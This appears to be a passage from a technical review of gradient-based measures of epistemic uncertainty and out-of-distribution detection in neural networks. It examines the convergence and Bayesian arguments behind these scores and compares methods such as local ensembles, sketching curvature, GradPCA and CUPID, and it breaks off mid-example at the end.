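The training loss of a large network often levels off without its gradient reaching zero. *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found this for an image classifier trained on ImageNet and for a language model. Later measurements were mixed. *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024) found that, with good optimisers, the gradient of the full training loss fell during training on CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT, but hardly fell for GPT-2 and rose on ImageNet. Random labels cannot explain why the gradient sometimes fails to shrink, because the gradients they produce cancel in the full loss at an optimum.

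Early stopping deliberately ends training before the weights reach the minimum of the training loss. Practitioners set some data aside and stop when performance on that data no longer improves, since training longer would fit chance features of the training set. Wang and Ji held back 10% of their training data to select their models, so the networks they tested may not have been at that minimum.

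Weight decay with a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² moves the minimum, so the average loss gradient there is −λθ instead of zero. This gradient can still be tiny. For example, if a network's logit is a single weight w, all labels are positive, and λ is 0.0005, the value Wang and Ji used, then the minimum is at w ≈ 5.8, where the predicted probability is 0.997 and the gradient has a size of 0.003. Weight decay even helps the argument here, because without it the loss has no finite minimum when all labels are the same.

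Normalisation layers make weight decay a larger problem. These layers rescale the signals inside the network, so multiplying the weights before them by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged. Shrinking these weights lowers the penalty without worsening the fit, so the minimisation never settles. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves that the penalised loss has no stationary point unless these weights are zero.

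Defazio derives what happens instead. For a layer followed by normalisation, the gradient is at right angles to the weights, so every training step lengthens them while weight decay shortens them. The two effects balance when the length of the gradient divided by the length of the weights equals

√(2λ/η)

where η is the learning rate. With λ = 0.0001 and η = 0.1 the ratio is about 0.045, and the normalised layers of a network trained on ImageNet with these settings converged to it. Practitioners usually lower the learning rate towards zero at the end of training, which raises the ratio. In one run with a language model of 120 million parameters, the gradient norm more than doubled near the end, and a corrected form of weight decay removed most of the increase. These are gradients averaged over batches of training examples, not scores for single inputs. Still, they suggest that gradient size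 depends partly on the training recipe, so a threshold chosen for one network may not suit another that knows its data equally well.

Label smoothing replaces the one-hot target with a softer one. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. A perfectly fitted network then gives the correct class a probability of 0.91, and the gradient of the smoothed loss is zero. But the predicted-label score still uses a one-hot target, so its prediction error has an L1 norm of 2 × 0.09 = 0.18 on every input, however familiar.

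Smoothing also consistently makes a network's uncertainty worse at picking out its errors, according to *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024). Xia and colleagues explain this using the gradient with respect to the logits, p − t. In the ten-class example, smoothing adds 0.09 to the downward pressure on the highest logit when the prediction is correct and removes 0.01 from it when the prediction is wrong, so correct predictions lose more of their lead. They tested scores computed from the network's output, but the gradient scores contain the same probabilities and could be degraded in the same way.

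Now suppose a very flexible network is trained until it fits every label, including the random ones. In the disease example, it would give a probability of illness near 1 to the 70% of training patients who fell ill and near 0 to the rest. The predicted-label gradient would be close to zero for all of them, so the score would no longer reflect the randomness of the outcome. The small gradients would not indicate knowledge either, because the prediction for a new patient with a similar scan would depend on which training patient is closest. Early stopping avoids this memorisation, but then the gradients on noisy inputs stay large for the reason given above.

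### CUPID's version of the argument

In *CUPID*, Xu and Fan (March 2026) base a new method on the same proposition. They restate it for a network's output f and add the condition that Δx is the largest change to a familiar input x that alters the output by no more than a small tolerance δ. They claim that the parameter gradient is zero at x and approaches zero at x + Δx as δ shrinks, and conclude that sensitivity to the weights indicates epistemic uncertainty.

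The condition replaces Wang and Ji's small ball with a set of inputs that share an output, and these inputs may be far apart. Linear regression shows why this is not enough. With weights (1, 1), the inputs (1, 2) and (11, −8) both give an output of 3, but their parameter gradients have lengths of 2.2 and 13.6. Moving any distance further in the same direction leaves the output unchanged, so a small δ does not keep Δx small, and Xu and Fan's Taylor expansion is unreliable when Δx is large. The condition does help for a classifier, because the prediction error stays small if the output stays close to certainty. But the features may still change, and the premise that the gradient is zero at x has the same weaknesses as before.

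CUPID itself never computes a parameter gradient. It is a small additional network that Xu and Fan insert at some layer of a trained network whose weights they leave unchanged. Call the features at that layer m and the rest of the network F, so that the prediction is F(m). One branch of CUPID produces altered features m′, and the epistemic score is the resulting change in the prediction:

U = ‖F(m) − F(m′)‖₁

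Xu and Fan train this branch on the original training data to minimise U − λ₁‖m′ − m‖₁, where λ₁ is a small positive constant. The branch learns to move the features as far as it can without changing the prediction. To first order, U is the sensitivity of the prediction to the features times the size of the move. A second branch learns to predict the variance of the error, which serves as the aleatoric score.

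The branch learned in training to preserve the prediction, and U is large when the branch fails to do so on a new input. The score therefore comes closer to testing whether the added network generalises to that input than to measuring the weights' sensitivity. Unlike gradient scores, it also requires the training data.

Xu and Fan tested CUPID on classifiers of eye photographs for glaucoma (GLV2) and of skin lesions (HAM10000). For OOD detection they used the glaucoma classifier with two other collections of eye photographs, PAPILA and ACRIMA, and with CIFAR-10. The AUROCs, in percent, are averages over three runs:

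| Test | Epistemic score | Aleatoric score | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on GLV2 | 76.9 | 87.0 | 76.8 |
| Errors on HAM10000 | 85.5 | 76.9 | 82.9 |
| OOD: PAPILA | 87.7 | 37.9 | 73.3 |
| OOD: ACRIMA | 97.8 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| OOD: CIFAR-10 | 89.8 | 98.3 | 88.7 |

The epistemic score did best on the other eye photographs, a good result given how subtle the differences between hospitals and cameras are. But the aleatoric score did better on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are far less familiar to a glaucoma classifier than eye photographs. Xu and Fan explain that the learned variance is high where inputs are both rare in training and unpredictable. If so, their aleatoric score also responds to unfamiliarity, and the two scores do not cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Xu and Fan attribute the split results on the error tests to noisier images in GLV2 and to seven unevenly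 sized classes in HAM10000. This is plausible, but two datasets are too few to confirm it.

In a third task, sharpening low-resolution images, the aleatoric score correlated better with the errors than the epistemic score did on all three collections of natural photographs. The epistemic score correlated better on brain scans, which differ strongly from the training images.

The tests that remove parts of the method are more informative about the theory. The term that pushes the features apart is the practical counterpart of the "largest change" in the restated proposition. Without it, the OOD results for the epistemic score fell only from 87.7% to 83.9% on PAPILA, from 97.8% to 97.7% on ACRIMA and from 89.8% to 87.5% on CIFAR-10, drops about as large as the variation between runs. Removing the aleatoric branch had a larger effect, lowering the epistemic result on PAPILA to 77.1%. The base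 classifiers had also stopped training early, after at most ten passes through the data. Xu and Fan did not compare CUPID with any score based on parameter gradients, so its results support CUPID but neither strengthen nor weaken the convergence argument.

### The missing converse

If every premise held and familiar inputs always had small gradients, a large gradient would show that an input is unfamiliar. But unfamiliar inputs could also have small gradients, and a detector based on gradient size would miss them. Given a hundred familiar and a hundred unfamiliar inputs, all the familiar ones would have small gradients, but the number of unfamiliar ones with small gradients could be anything from zero to a hundred. At zero, gradient size would separate the groups perfectly, and at a hundred, a small gradient would be no evidence of familiarity.

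Wang and Ji do not claim to have proved the second half. They write that, "intuitively", unfamiliar data "often" have non-zero gradients. Refining the proof could not establish this, because the proof starts from an equation with one term for each training input near x. An input far from all the training data contributes no term to any such equation, so the optimality of the weights does not directly constrain its gradient. The size of that gradient depends on how the network extrapolates.

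## The argument from Bayesian statistics: gradient size as predictive variance

The second argument for gradient scores starts from the posterior over the weights. The posterior gives every prediction a variance, so this argument also covers inputs far from the training data. Grünefeld and colleagues use two approximations to derive the squared length of the prediction gradient as an estimate of that variance.

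### From the posterior variance to the gradient norm

Let θ* be the trained weights and p(θ) the probability that the network gives to one class at a fixed input when its weights are θ. The epistemic uncertainty is the variance of p(θ) over the posterior. The first approximation replaces p(θ) with a straight-line function that has the same value and slope at θ*:

p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*)

Here g is the prediction gradient at θ*. The first term is the same for every θ and adds no variance. The second is a weighted sum of the deviations of the individual weights, and the variance of such a sum follows from the parameter covariance Σ:

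Var[p] ≈ gᵀΣg

Statisticians call this the delta method. It is easier to read along the axes of the posterior, the perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in which the weights vary independently, with variances s₁, s₂, …:

gᵀΣg = s₁(v₁ᵀg)² + s₂(v₂ᵀg)² + …

Each term multiplies the posterior variance along one direction in parameter space by the squared sensitivity of the prediction to that direction. A prediction is therefore uncertain if it depends on directions that the training data constrain only weakly.

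The second approximation is the isotropy assumption, which gives all the variances the same value σ². The squares (vᵢᵀg)² add up to the squared length of g, so

Var[p] ≈ σ²‖g‖²

For example, the two-weight classifier from the first section gives class 1 a probability of 0.73 at the input (2, 1). Its prediction gradient there is about (0.39, 0.20), with a squared length of 0.19. If the weights are independent under the posterior, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, then σ² is 0.01 and the variance of the probability is 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.0019, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.044.

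A user without the training data does not know σ², so Grünefeld and colleagues set it to 1. This does not change the ranking of inputs within one network, but it prevents comparisons between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates, or between two networks. The group trained a classifier to predict whether an answer was correct from the uncertainty estimates of three language models, then applied it to a fourth. The classifier did no better than chance, and on some held-out models the relation between gradient size and correctness was reversed. Dividing by the squared length of the weight vector did not solve the problem.

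### The companion estimate of aleatoric uncertainty

The aleatoric part of the variance is the posterior average of p(1 − p). Grünefeld and colleagues estimate it by p*(1 − p*), where p* = p(θ*) is the trained network's own probability. This needs no gradient at all. To justify it they apply the same straight-line approximation to h = p(1 − p):

E[h] ≈ h(θ*) + ∇hᵀ(E[θ] − θ*)

They remove the second term by assuming that the trained network's prediction equals the posterior average, p* = E[p]. With the linear form of p, this gives gᵀ(E[θ] − θ*) = 0. They conclude that E[θ] = θ*, and that one input with a nonzero gradient is enough to establish it. That is too strong, because one such equation allows E[θ] and θ* to differ in any direction perpendicular to g. The second term is still zero, though, because ∇h = (1 − 2p*)g.

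A larger difficulty lies in what the estimate measures. If p* is the posterior average, the total variance of the outcome is exactly p*(1 − p*), and the law of total variance gives

E[p(1 − p)] = p*(1 − p*) − Var[p]

The estimate is thus the total variance, so it overstates the aleatoric part by the epistemic part. In the two-weight classifier the excess is negligible, at 0.0019 out of 0.197. For the coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value, the estimate is 0.25 and the true aleatoric part is 0.167. The error is largest when epistemic uncertainty is large, and adding the two estimates to get a total counts the epistemic part twice. Subtracting the epistemic part would require σ², which is unknown.

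### What the derivation needs from the posterior

The straight-line approximation requires the posterior to be narrow compared with the distance over which the prediction curves. Suppose the plausible weight settings put a classifier's logit at either 1.8 or 2.2, with equal probability. The predicted probabilities are then 0.858 and 0.900, with a variance of 0.000443, and the straight line through the midpoint gives 0.000441. If the logit is instead 0 or 4, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, with a variance of 0.058, but the straight line gives 0.044. The assumption that the average prediction equals the prediction at the midpoint also fails, since the average is 0.74 and the midpoint gives 0.88. Grünefeld and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is incorrect in practice but keep it because the decomposition requires it.

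The derivation also holds only if the posterior has one relevant peak, because g is only informative about the area around θ*. Suppose the two equally good weight settings from the first section, which gave an image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, lie at separate peaks. The variance between their predictions is 0.16, but if the prediction hardly changes near either peak, the gradient is close to zero at both.

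The posterior over a neural network's weights has many peaks. Some represent the same function, since swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the output. These duplicates don't add to the predictive variance. Peaks that represent different functions are a problem for using gradient size to measure that variance, because the gradient at a single trained setting contains no information about how those functions disagree.

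### A regression in which the ranking reverses

The isotropy assumption can fail even when everything else in the derivation is exact. Consider, as an illustration, a linear regression with two weights, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise of variance 1. The training set has a hundred inputs at (1, 0) and a single input at (0, 1). If X is the matrix with these inputs as its rows, then XᵀX = diag(100, 1). With no prior preference among the weights, the posterior is Gaussian with covariance

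Σ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ = diag(0.01, 1)

The data have determined the first weight a hundred times as precisely as the second, measured by variance. The gradient is again the input x itself, which gives the following values for two new inputs:

| Input | Squared gradient norm ‖g‖² | True variance gᵀΣg |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 9 | 0.09 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The gradient norm ranks (3, 0) as the more uncertain input, although the variance of its prediction is less than a tenth of the other input's. The output is exactly linear in the weights and the posterior has one peak, so the isotropy assumption causes the whole error.

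The more unequal the widths are, the more the ranking can go wrong. The true variance always lies between s_min‖g‖² and s_max‖g‖², where s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest variances along the posterior's axes. The gradient norm therefore ranks two inputs correctly if their squared norms differ by more than a factor of s_max/s_min. In the example this factor is 100 and the squared norms differ only by a factor of 9, so a reversal is possible. In the regression tests of Grünefeld and colleagues, a model with two weights had a ratio of 3.2, and its squared gradient norms had a correlation of 0.98 with the variances from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. A network with 97 weights had a ratio of about 15,000 and a correlation of 0.73. Using the covariance from the Laplace approximation raised the correlation to 0.93. A large ratio doesn't always cause reversals, because the gradients of the relevant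 inputs may all point in directions of similar width.

Whether the posterior is equally wide in every direction also depends on the units of the weights. In the example, replacing w₁ with u = 10w₁ turns the prediction into (x₁/10)u + x₂w₂, which is the same function. The variance of u is 1, so the posterior is now isotropic, and the squared gradient norms are 0.09 and 1, the correct values. Many neural networks allow similar changes. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero, one can multiply all the weights into a unit, including its bias, by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10. This changes the gradient norms but leaves every output the same. The delta method gives the same answer in all these versions if Σ is converted along with the weights. The plain norm varies between versions, and nothing in the derivation implies that training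 will end in the one where it is correct.

In linear regression, the correctly weighted quantity is called the hat-value, or leverage. It is the derivative of the fitted prediction at a training point with respect to that point's own label, and outliers tend to have high values. Its formula is xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, which equals gᵀΣg with unit noise. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) uses the hat-value as an analogy to explain why gradients should be large on unfamiliar inputs. In the example above, each of the hundred inputs at (1, 0) has a hat-value of 0.01, and the lone input at (0, 1) has a hat-value of 1, because nothing else constrains the second weight. All 101 gradients have length 1, so the analogy supports the weighted form but not the unweighted norm. The paper itself takes the Fisher information metric as the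 natural measure of gradient size and develops approximations to it.

### Unlimited data and the shape of the posterior

Wang and Ji try to derive isotropy by assuming unlimited training data. According to their Proposition 3.1, the posterior then approaches a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance σ²I, where θ* is the trained weights, I is the identity matrix and σ is small. Sampling from this Gaussian means adding a small amount of independent noise, with equal variance, to every trained weight.

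Their proof uses the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. For a model with a fixed number of weights and suitable regularity, this theorem states that the posterior after n training examples approaches a Gaussian with covariance

Σ ≈ (1/n) F⁻¹

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures the curvature contributed by an average example. Wang and Ji then observe that (1/n)F⁻¹ shrinks to zero as n grows, and that σ²I shrinks to zero with σ. The difference between the two covariances therefore also shrinks to zero, and they conclude that one can replace the other.

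More data lowers the uncertainty everywhere but doesn't correct the order in which the gradient norm ranks the inputs. If the regression example has m copies of its training set, the covariance is diag(0.01, 1)/m. The variances at the two new inputs are then 0.09/m and 1/m, while the squared gradient norms are still 9 and 1. With a million copies, both predictions are almost certain, but the second still has about eleven times the variance of the first, and the gradient norm still ranks the first as more uncertain.

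The convergence that the proposition asserts also fails. The proposition measures closeness by the largest gap between the two probability densities. As a Gaussian over two weights narrows, its peak density grows in proportion to m, and so does the gap between the elongated posterior and a round Gaussian, whatever the value of σ.

Proposition 3.1 would hold if F were a multiple of the identity, but that is the isotropy assumption again. Grünefeld and colleagues treat isotropy as an approximation that needs support from evidence on large networks, which is more defensible than deriving it from dataset size.

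### How much data the finite-sample bound requires

Proposition 3.2 is the version for limited data. It bounds the total variation distance between the posterior and the isotropic Gaussian, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same set of weight settings. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and can never exceed 1. With d weights and n examples, the bound is

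D_TV ≤ √(½K) + c₃ d/√n + c(c₃² + c₄) d²/n

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the isotropic Gaussian to the Laplace approximation of the posterior. The numbers c₃ and c₄ come from the third and fourth derivatives of the average training loss with the prior included, and c is a fixed constant. Wang and Ji argue that the bound goes to zero because the Laplace covariance does.

For the first term this repeats the mistake of Proposition 3.1. The divergence K depends on the shapes of the two Gaussians and does not change when both shrink by the same factor. If λ₁ to λ_d are the curvatures along the posterior's axes, the best choice of σ² leaves

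K = (d/2) log(arithmetic mean of the λ / geometric mean of the λ)

In the regression example, the arithmetic mean of 100 and 1 is 50.5 and the geometric mean is 10, so K is 1.62. The first term is then 0.90, close to the trivial limit of 1, for any number of copies of the training set. The factor d makes the term much larger in real networks. With 11 million weights, an arithmetic mean only 1% above the geometric mean gives a first term of about 165.

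The other two terms measure how far the posterior is from any Gaussian. Wang and Ji take them from Katsevich (2023), *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions*, and note that these terms require n to be far larger than d². For CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, on 90% of the 50,000 training images. So n is 45,000, while d² is about 120 trillion, which is about 2.7 billion times larger, and d/√n is about 52,000. Wang and Ji concede that their assumptions are hard to achieve, but suggest that most datasets are large enough in practice, especially with data augmentation, which adds cropped, flipped or rotated copies of the images. Even if augmentation made each image count as a thousand independent ones, n would still be about 2.7 million times smaller than d².

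A sharper general theorem could not remove the requirement that n exceed d². Katsevich proves, for an idealised posterior from logistic regression, that the distance to the Laplace approximation is at least a constant times d/√n in the range where that ratio is small. *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (2023) likewise concludes that the condition cannot be relaxed in general. *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein von Mises Theorem* (2023) establishes the same dependence on dimension for the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, with an additional factor that depends on the model. Earlier results had required more data, with n exceeding d³.

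Having more than d² examples may not be enough either, because c₃ and c₄ can grow with the number of weights, as Katsevich warns. Her theorem also requires the loss to have a unique global minimum, with positive curvature in every direction there. A network with hidden units does not meet the first condition, because swapping two of those units gives another equally deep minimum.

Even so, gᵀΣg could still be accurate for a particular prediction. Total variation compares two distributions over all 11 million weights, while the delta method needs only the posterior's spread along one gradient. That spread could be nearly right even when the distributions hardly overlap, but Proposition 3.2 provides no evidence that it is.

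### A bound on a term that is always zero

Wang and Ji connect gradients to weight perturbations more directly in Proposition 3.5. Let Δ be a small random change to the weights, and let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original prediction to the changed one:

D = Σ_c p_c(θ*) log[ p_c(θ*) / p_c(θ* + Δ) ]

The proposition states that the average of D is at most the ExGrad score times the average length of Δ:

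E[D] ≤ E‖Δ‖ · Σ_c p_c ‖∇ log p_c‖

The proof replaces log p_c(θ* + Δ) with its first-order expansion, which turns the divergence into

−(Σ_c p_c ∇ log p_c)ᵀ Δ

and then bounds the size of this expression by the sum of the individual norms. But the bracket is exactly zero, by the identity that makes NEGrad zero on every input. It could not be otherwise. A divergence is never negative and is zero when Δ is zero, so it has a minimum there and no slope. Wang and Ji have therefore shown that ExGrad is an upper bound on zero.

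The stated inequality still holds for sufficiently small changes, because D shrinks with the square of the length of Δ, while the right-hand side shrinks only with the length. But the same reasoning proves the inequality with any positive score in place of ExGrad, including one that equals 1 on every input, so it gives no reason to prefer gradients.

### The leading term is the trace of the Fisher information

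To find out how a small perturbation really changes the prediction, one has to expand to second order. Each log-probability then contributes an extra term ½Δᵀ(∇² log p_c)Δ, where ∇² denotes the matrix of second derivatives. By the chain rule,

∇² log p_c = ∇²p_c / p_c − (∇ log p_c)(∇ log p_c)ᵀ

Averaging over the classes with weights p_c turns the first part into the sum of the matrices ∇²p_c. This sum is zero, again because the probabilities always add up to 1. The second part gives minus the Fisher information matrix at the input x:

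F(x) = Σ_c p_c (∇ log p_c)(∇ log p_c)ᵀ

The minus sign in the divergence cancels this one, so D ≈ ½ΔᵀF(x)Δ. Now let the entries of Δ be independent, with mean zero and variance σ². Products of different entries average to zero and each square averages to σ², which leaves only the diagonal of F(x). The sum of its diagonal entries is the trace, tr F(x), and the trace of (∇ log p_c)(∇ log p_c)ᵀ is the squared length of ∇ log p_c. Therefore

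E[D] ≈ ½σ² tr F(x) = ½σ² Σ_c p_c ‖∇ log p_c‖²

The sum on the right is the expected squared gradient norm for a label drawn from the network's own prediction. Wang and Ji can therefore relate gradient size to epistemic uncertainty by an approximate equality instead of a loose bound. Their definition of epistemic uncertainty reverses the order of the two predictions in the divergence, but the leading term is the same in either order.

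Unlike ExGrad, tr F(x) squares each gradient norm before averaging. The average of the squares is never below the square of the average, so tr F(x) is at least the square of ExGrad. ExGrad thus gives a lower bound on the effect of a perturbation, so a high score implies a sensitive prediction, but a low score does not imply a stable one. The two measures can also rank inputs differently. With two classes, tr F(x) is p(1 − p)‖∇z‖² and ExGrad is 2p(1 − p)‖∇z‖, where z is the logit. Suppose one input has p = 0.5 and ‖∇z‖ = 1, and another has p = 0.9 and ‖∇z‖ = 2. The first has the higher ExGrad (0.50 versus 0.36), but the second has the higher trace (0.36 versus 0.25). Wang and Ji's own score, REGrad, squares the norms but weights them by √p_c where the derivation gives p_c, so it gives improbable classes more weight than this argument supports.

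The trace also has a simple relation to the variance estimate of Grünefeld and colleagues. Since ∇ log p_c = ∇p_c/p_c,

tr F(x) = Σ_c ‖∇p_c‖² / p_c

In the divergence, each class contributes its squared prediction gradient divided by its probability, so the same change in probability counts for more when the probability is small. A move from 0.01 to 0.02 adds much more to the divergence than a move from 0.50 to 0.51, although both count equally in the variance estimate.

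Wang and Ji's OOD tests include both ExGrad and a method that perturbs the weights and measures the resulting divergence. On the six tests with networks trained on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the two methods' AUROCs are within half a percentage point of each other, as one would expect if both measure much the same sensitivity. But with the network trained on CIFAR-100, ExGrad's AUROC is 80.0% against SVHN and 76.9% against LSUN, a set of scene photographs, while weight perturbation's is 51.0% and 39.4%. The perturbations may have been too large for the second-order expansion to apply to this much deeper network, ResNet-152. A comparison with tr F(x) at several values of σ could test this, but Wang and Ji do not report one.

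The repaired result applies to equal, independent noise in every weight. To describe posterior uncertainty, the perturbations must instead follow the parameter covariance Σ, and the leading term becomes ½ tr(F(x)Σ). *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) uses this quantity, without the constant ½, as its score and estimates Σ from the training data. With an isotropic prior of variance ε², the score equals its value before training, ε² tr F(x), minus the sensitivity in directions that the training data constrained. In the regression example, a prior variance of 1 gives predictive variances of 9 at (3, 0) and 1 at (0, 1) before training. The training data reduce the first by 8.91 and the second by 0.50, leaving 0.09 and 0.50.

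## Whether the gradient must be weighted by what the training data constrained

In the regression example, the gradient norm ranked the two inputs wrongly because it included sensitivity in a direction that the training data had already constrained. Several methods remove or shrink that part of the gradient before measuring the gradient's size. Unlike the plain norm, these methods all need the training data. Whether a user without the data can rely on the plain norm therefore depends on how much accuracy the weighting adds.

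### Removing the constrained directions

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, look for predictions that the training data leave undetermined. They imagine many networks close to the trained one in weight space, all with nearly the same training loss. If these networks disagree about an input, the data have not settled the prediction. To estimate the disagreement without building the networks, they use the Hessian of the training loss, whose eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space and whose eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. The method has three steps:

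1. Find the m directions with the highest curvature and collect them as the columns of a matrix U.
2. Compute the prediction gradient g at the new input.
3. Subtract the part of g that lies along those m directions, and take the length of the remainder as the score:

E_m = ‖g − UUᵀg‖

Moving the weights along a flat direction hardly changes the training loss, so the remainder measures how much the prediction can change with little effect on the fit. Madras and colleagues prove that, to first order, the score is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction when random noise of equal size is added to the weights in all the remaining directions. They therefore still assume isotropy, but only in the directions that training constrained weakly. In the regression example, the curvatures are 100 and 1. With m = 1, the scores for (3, 0) and (0, 1) are 0 and 1, which is the correct order.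 The plain norms are 3 and 1, which reverses it.

The Laplace approximation uses the same directions but divides each squared component by its curvature, so it becomes unstable when some curvatures are close to zero. Local ensembles avoid the division, but the user has to choose m. If m is too small, the score still includes directions that the data constrained, and if it is too large, the score leaves out some that the data did not constrain. To find the m directions, Madras and colleagues use the Lanczos iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian and keeps each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. This avoids storing the Hessian, but the user still has to store the m vectors, each with one entry per weight.

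Madras and colleagues trained twenty networks, differing only in random seed, on each of four small tabular datasets, and compared the score with the standard deviation of the twenty predictions. The correlation was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both Boston house prices and abalone age, and 0.50 for diabetes progression. They averaged the score over the twenty networks, so the score from a single network may correlate less well.

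The results on photographs were mixed. From CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with labelled attributes, Madras and colleagues selected training images in which two attributes always occurred together, such as being male and wearing glasses. The network learned to predict one of them, and the score had to pick out test images in which the two attributes differed. The networks misclassified at least 90% of those images. One version of the score used the prediction gradient. Another computed the loss gradient for each possible label and kept the lowest score. The table compares their AUROCs, in percent, with a baseline that uses only the highest predicted probability:

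| Attribute to predict, and the one paired with it | Prediction gradient | Loss gradient | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, glasses | 36.4 | 77.0 | 73.8 |
| Male, hat | 54.4 | 68.4 | 67.7 |
| Attractive, glasses | 51.9 | 45.4 | 46.1 |
| Attractive, hat | 58.2 | 45.6 | 43.3 |

The derivation applies to the prediction gradient, which was useful in at most one of the four tests. The loss version closely followed the probability baseline, even where both were worse than guessing. Madras and colleagues suspect that this is due to the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. In these tests, removing 3,000 high-curvature directions left a score that contained little information beyond the network's confidence.

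### Compressing the curvature in one pass over the data

Sketching Curvature (Sharma et al., 2021) shrinks the gradient more in directions that the training data constrain more, instead of removing the constrained part entirely. In a direction where the data contribute λ times as much precision as the prior, it subtracts a fraction λ/(λ + 1) of the squared sensitivity. This fraction is close to zero when λ is small, so the method needs only the k directions in which the Fisher matrix is largest.

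The full Fisher matrix for a million weights has a trillion entries. Sharma and colleagues avoid building it by multiplying each training example's contribution by two random matrices with few rows, which produces a small "sketch" of that contribution. Because the multiplication is linear, adding these sketches gives a sketch of the full matrix, so one pass over the training data is enough. A standard algorithm then recovers the top k directions. To recover 100 of them, the recommended sketch needs 604 numbers per weight, or 604 million for a million weights. Leaving out the other directions subtracts too little, so the approximation can only overstate the uncertainty.

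With k = 0, nothing is subtracted and the score is the unweighted trace of the Fisher matrix, so varying k directly tests whether the weighting helps. On a regression task with rotated handwritten digits, a higher k generally gave a higher AUROC, although the gains shrank as k grew. Across six tasks, including one with images from a camera on an aircraft's wing, the method often matched or exceeded an ensemble of five separately trained networks, and it beat local ensembles on many of the tasks.

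CIFAR-10 was the exception. When applied to all the layers of a ready-made 121-layer classifier, the method did worse than the entropy of the network's prediction, although its AUROC was still above 90%. Restricting it to the last 15% of the layers helped considerably. Sharma and colleagues suspect that early layers detect generic patterns found in almost any photograph, and so are little help in judging whether an input is familiar. But the restriction also left fewer weights to store, which let them raise k as far as their hardware allowed, so the gain may have come partly from subtracting more of the constrained directions.

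### Using the direction and discarding the length

Two later methods also find the directions typical of the training data's gradients, but they use them to test whether a new gradient points the same way. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that, in well-trained classifiers, the gradients of images from the same class tend to point in similar directions. With C classes, the gradients of familiar images should then lie close to a subspace with about C dimensions, however many weights the network has.

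GradPCA computes the average gradient of each class over the training set and subtracts the overall average from each. A principal component analysis of these C vectors gives the subspace. For a new input, the method computes the gradient of the average logit, by default with respect to the last hidden layer only, and subtracts the same overall average. If ḡ is the result and P projects onto the subspace, the score is

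s = ‖Pḡ‖ / ‖ḡ‖

A score near 1 means that the centred gradient points in a familiar direction, and a low score marks the input as OOD. Doubling ḡ leaves the score unchanged because the length cancels. GradPCA therefore tests familiarity rather than estimating variance, and the two can rank inputs differently. Suppose one centred gradient has a component of length 3 inside the subspace and 1 outside, and another has 0.1 inside and 0.3 outside. Local ensembles with the same subspace would score them 1 and 0.3, which ranks the first prediction as more uncertain. GradPCA would score them 0.95 and 0.32, which ranks the second input as less familiar.

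Seleznova and colleagues tested networks that had first learned from a large general collection of photographs, and networks trained only on the dataset in question. The table gives averages over several OOD datasets, in percent, next to the rival method with the highest AUROC:

| Network | GradPCA: AUROC | GradPCA: FPR95 | Best rival: AUROC | Best rival: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 94.0 | 27.9 | 93.2 | 28.3 |
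| CIFAR-100 only | 86.0 | 67.8 | 88.6 | 51.3 |
| ImageNet, pretrained | 82.1 | 66.2 | 74.7 | 62.0 |
| ImageNet only | 90.2 | 36.6 | 91.7 | 29.4 |

No method was best in every test, but GradPCA had the highest average AUROC over these four networks and two trained on CIFAR-10. Several other methods that did well on one network failed on another. The comparison does not include GradNorm or any other score that uses only the gradient's length, so it does not measure how much direction adds to a gradient score. Seleznova and colleagues note that the approach works only if unfamiliar inputs produce gradients outside the subspace, which the theory does not guarantee.

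Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had earlier used similar subspaces differently, to compress gradients for existing detectors. They differentiate −log Σₖ exp(zₖ), where the zₖ are the logits, so they need no label. The gradient is minus the average of the logit gradients, weighted by the network's probabilities. It differs from the NEGrad average, which vanishes because it uses log-probabilities instead of logits. They standardise each entry of the gradient with its mean and variance over the training data, then project the result onto the subspace. The resulting low-dimensional vector goes to an existing detector, such as one based on the distance to the nearest training examples.

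On ImageNet with a 50-layer network, the best version of the method lowered the FPR95 by 11.15 percentage points and raised the AUROC by 2.82 points compared with the best earlier method. This version also uses information from the forward pass, so part of the gain may come from combining it with gradients. The subspace measurements are more useful here. For ten classes, the ten average gradients did not capture about 68% of the length of a test image's gradient, or nearly half of its squared length. With two hundred principal directions, the uncaptured part fell to 8% of the length, or less than 1% of the squared length. Gradients from familiar images therefore occupy a small part of weight space, but that part can have many more dimensions than there are classes.

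### The same function with different gradient norms

Rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit, which changes the gradient norm but not the output, can also reverse the order of two inputs. As an illustration, take a network with two such units and one output:

f = v₁·relu(u₁x₁) + v₂·relu(u₂x₂)

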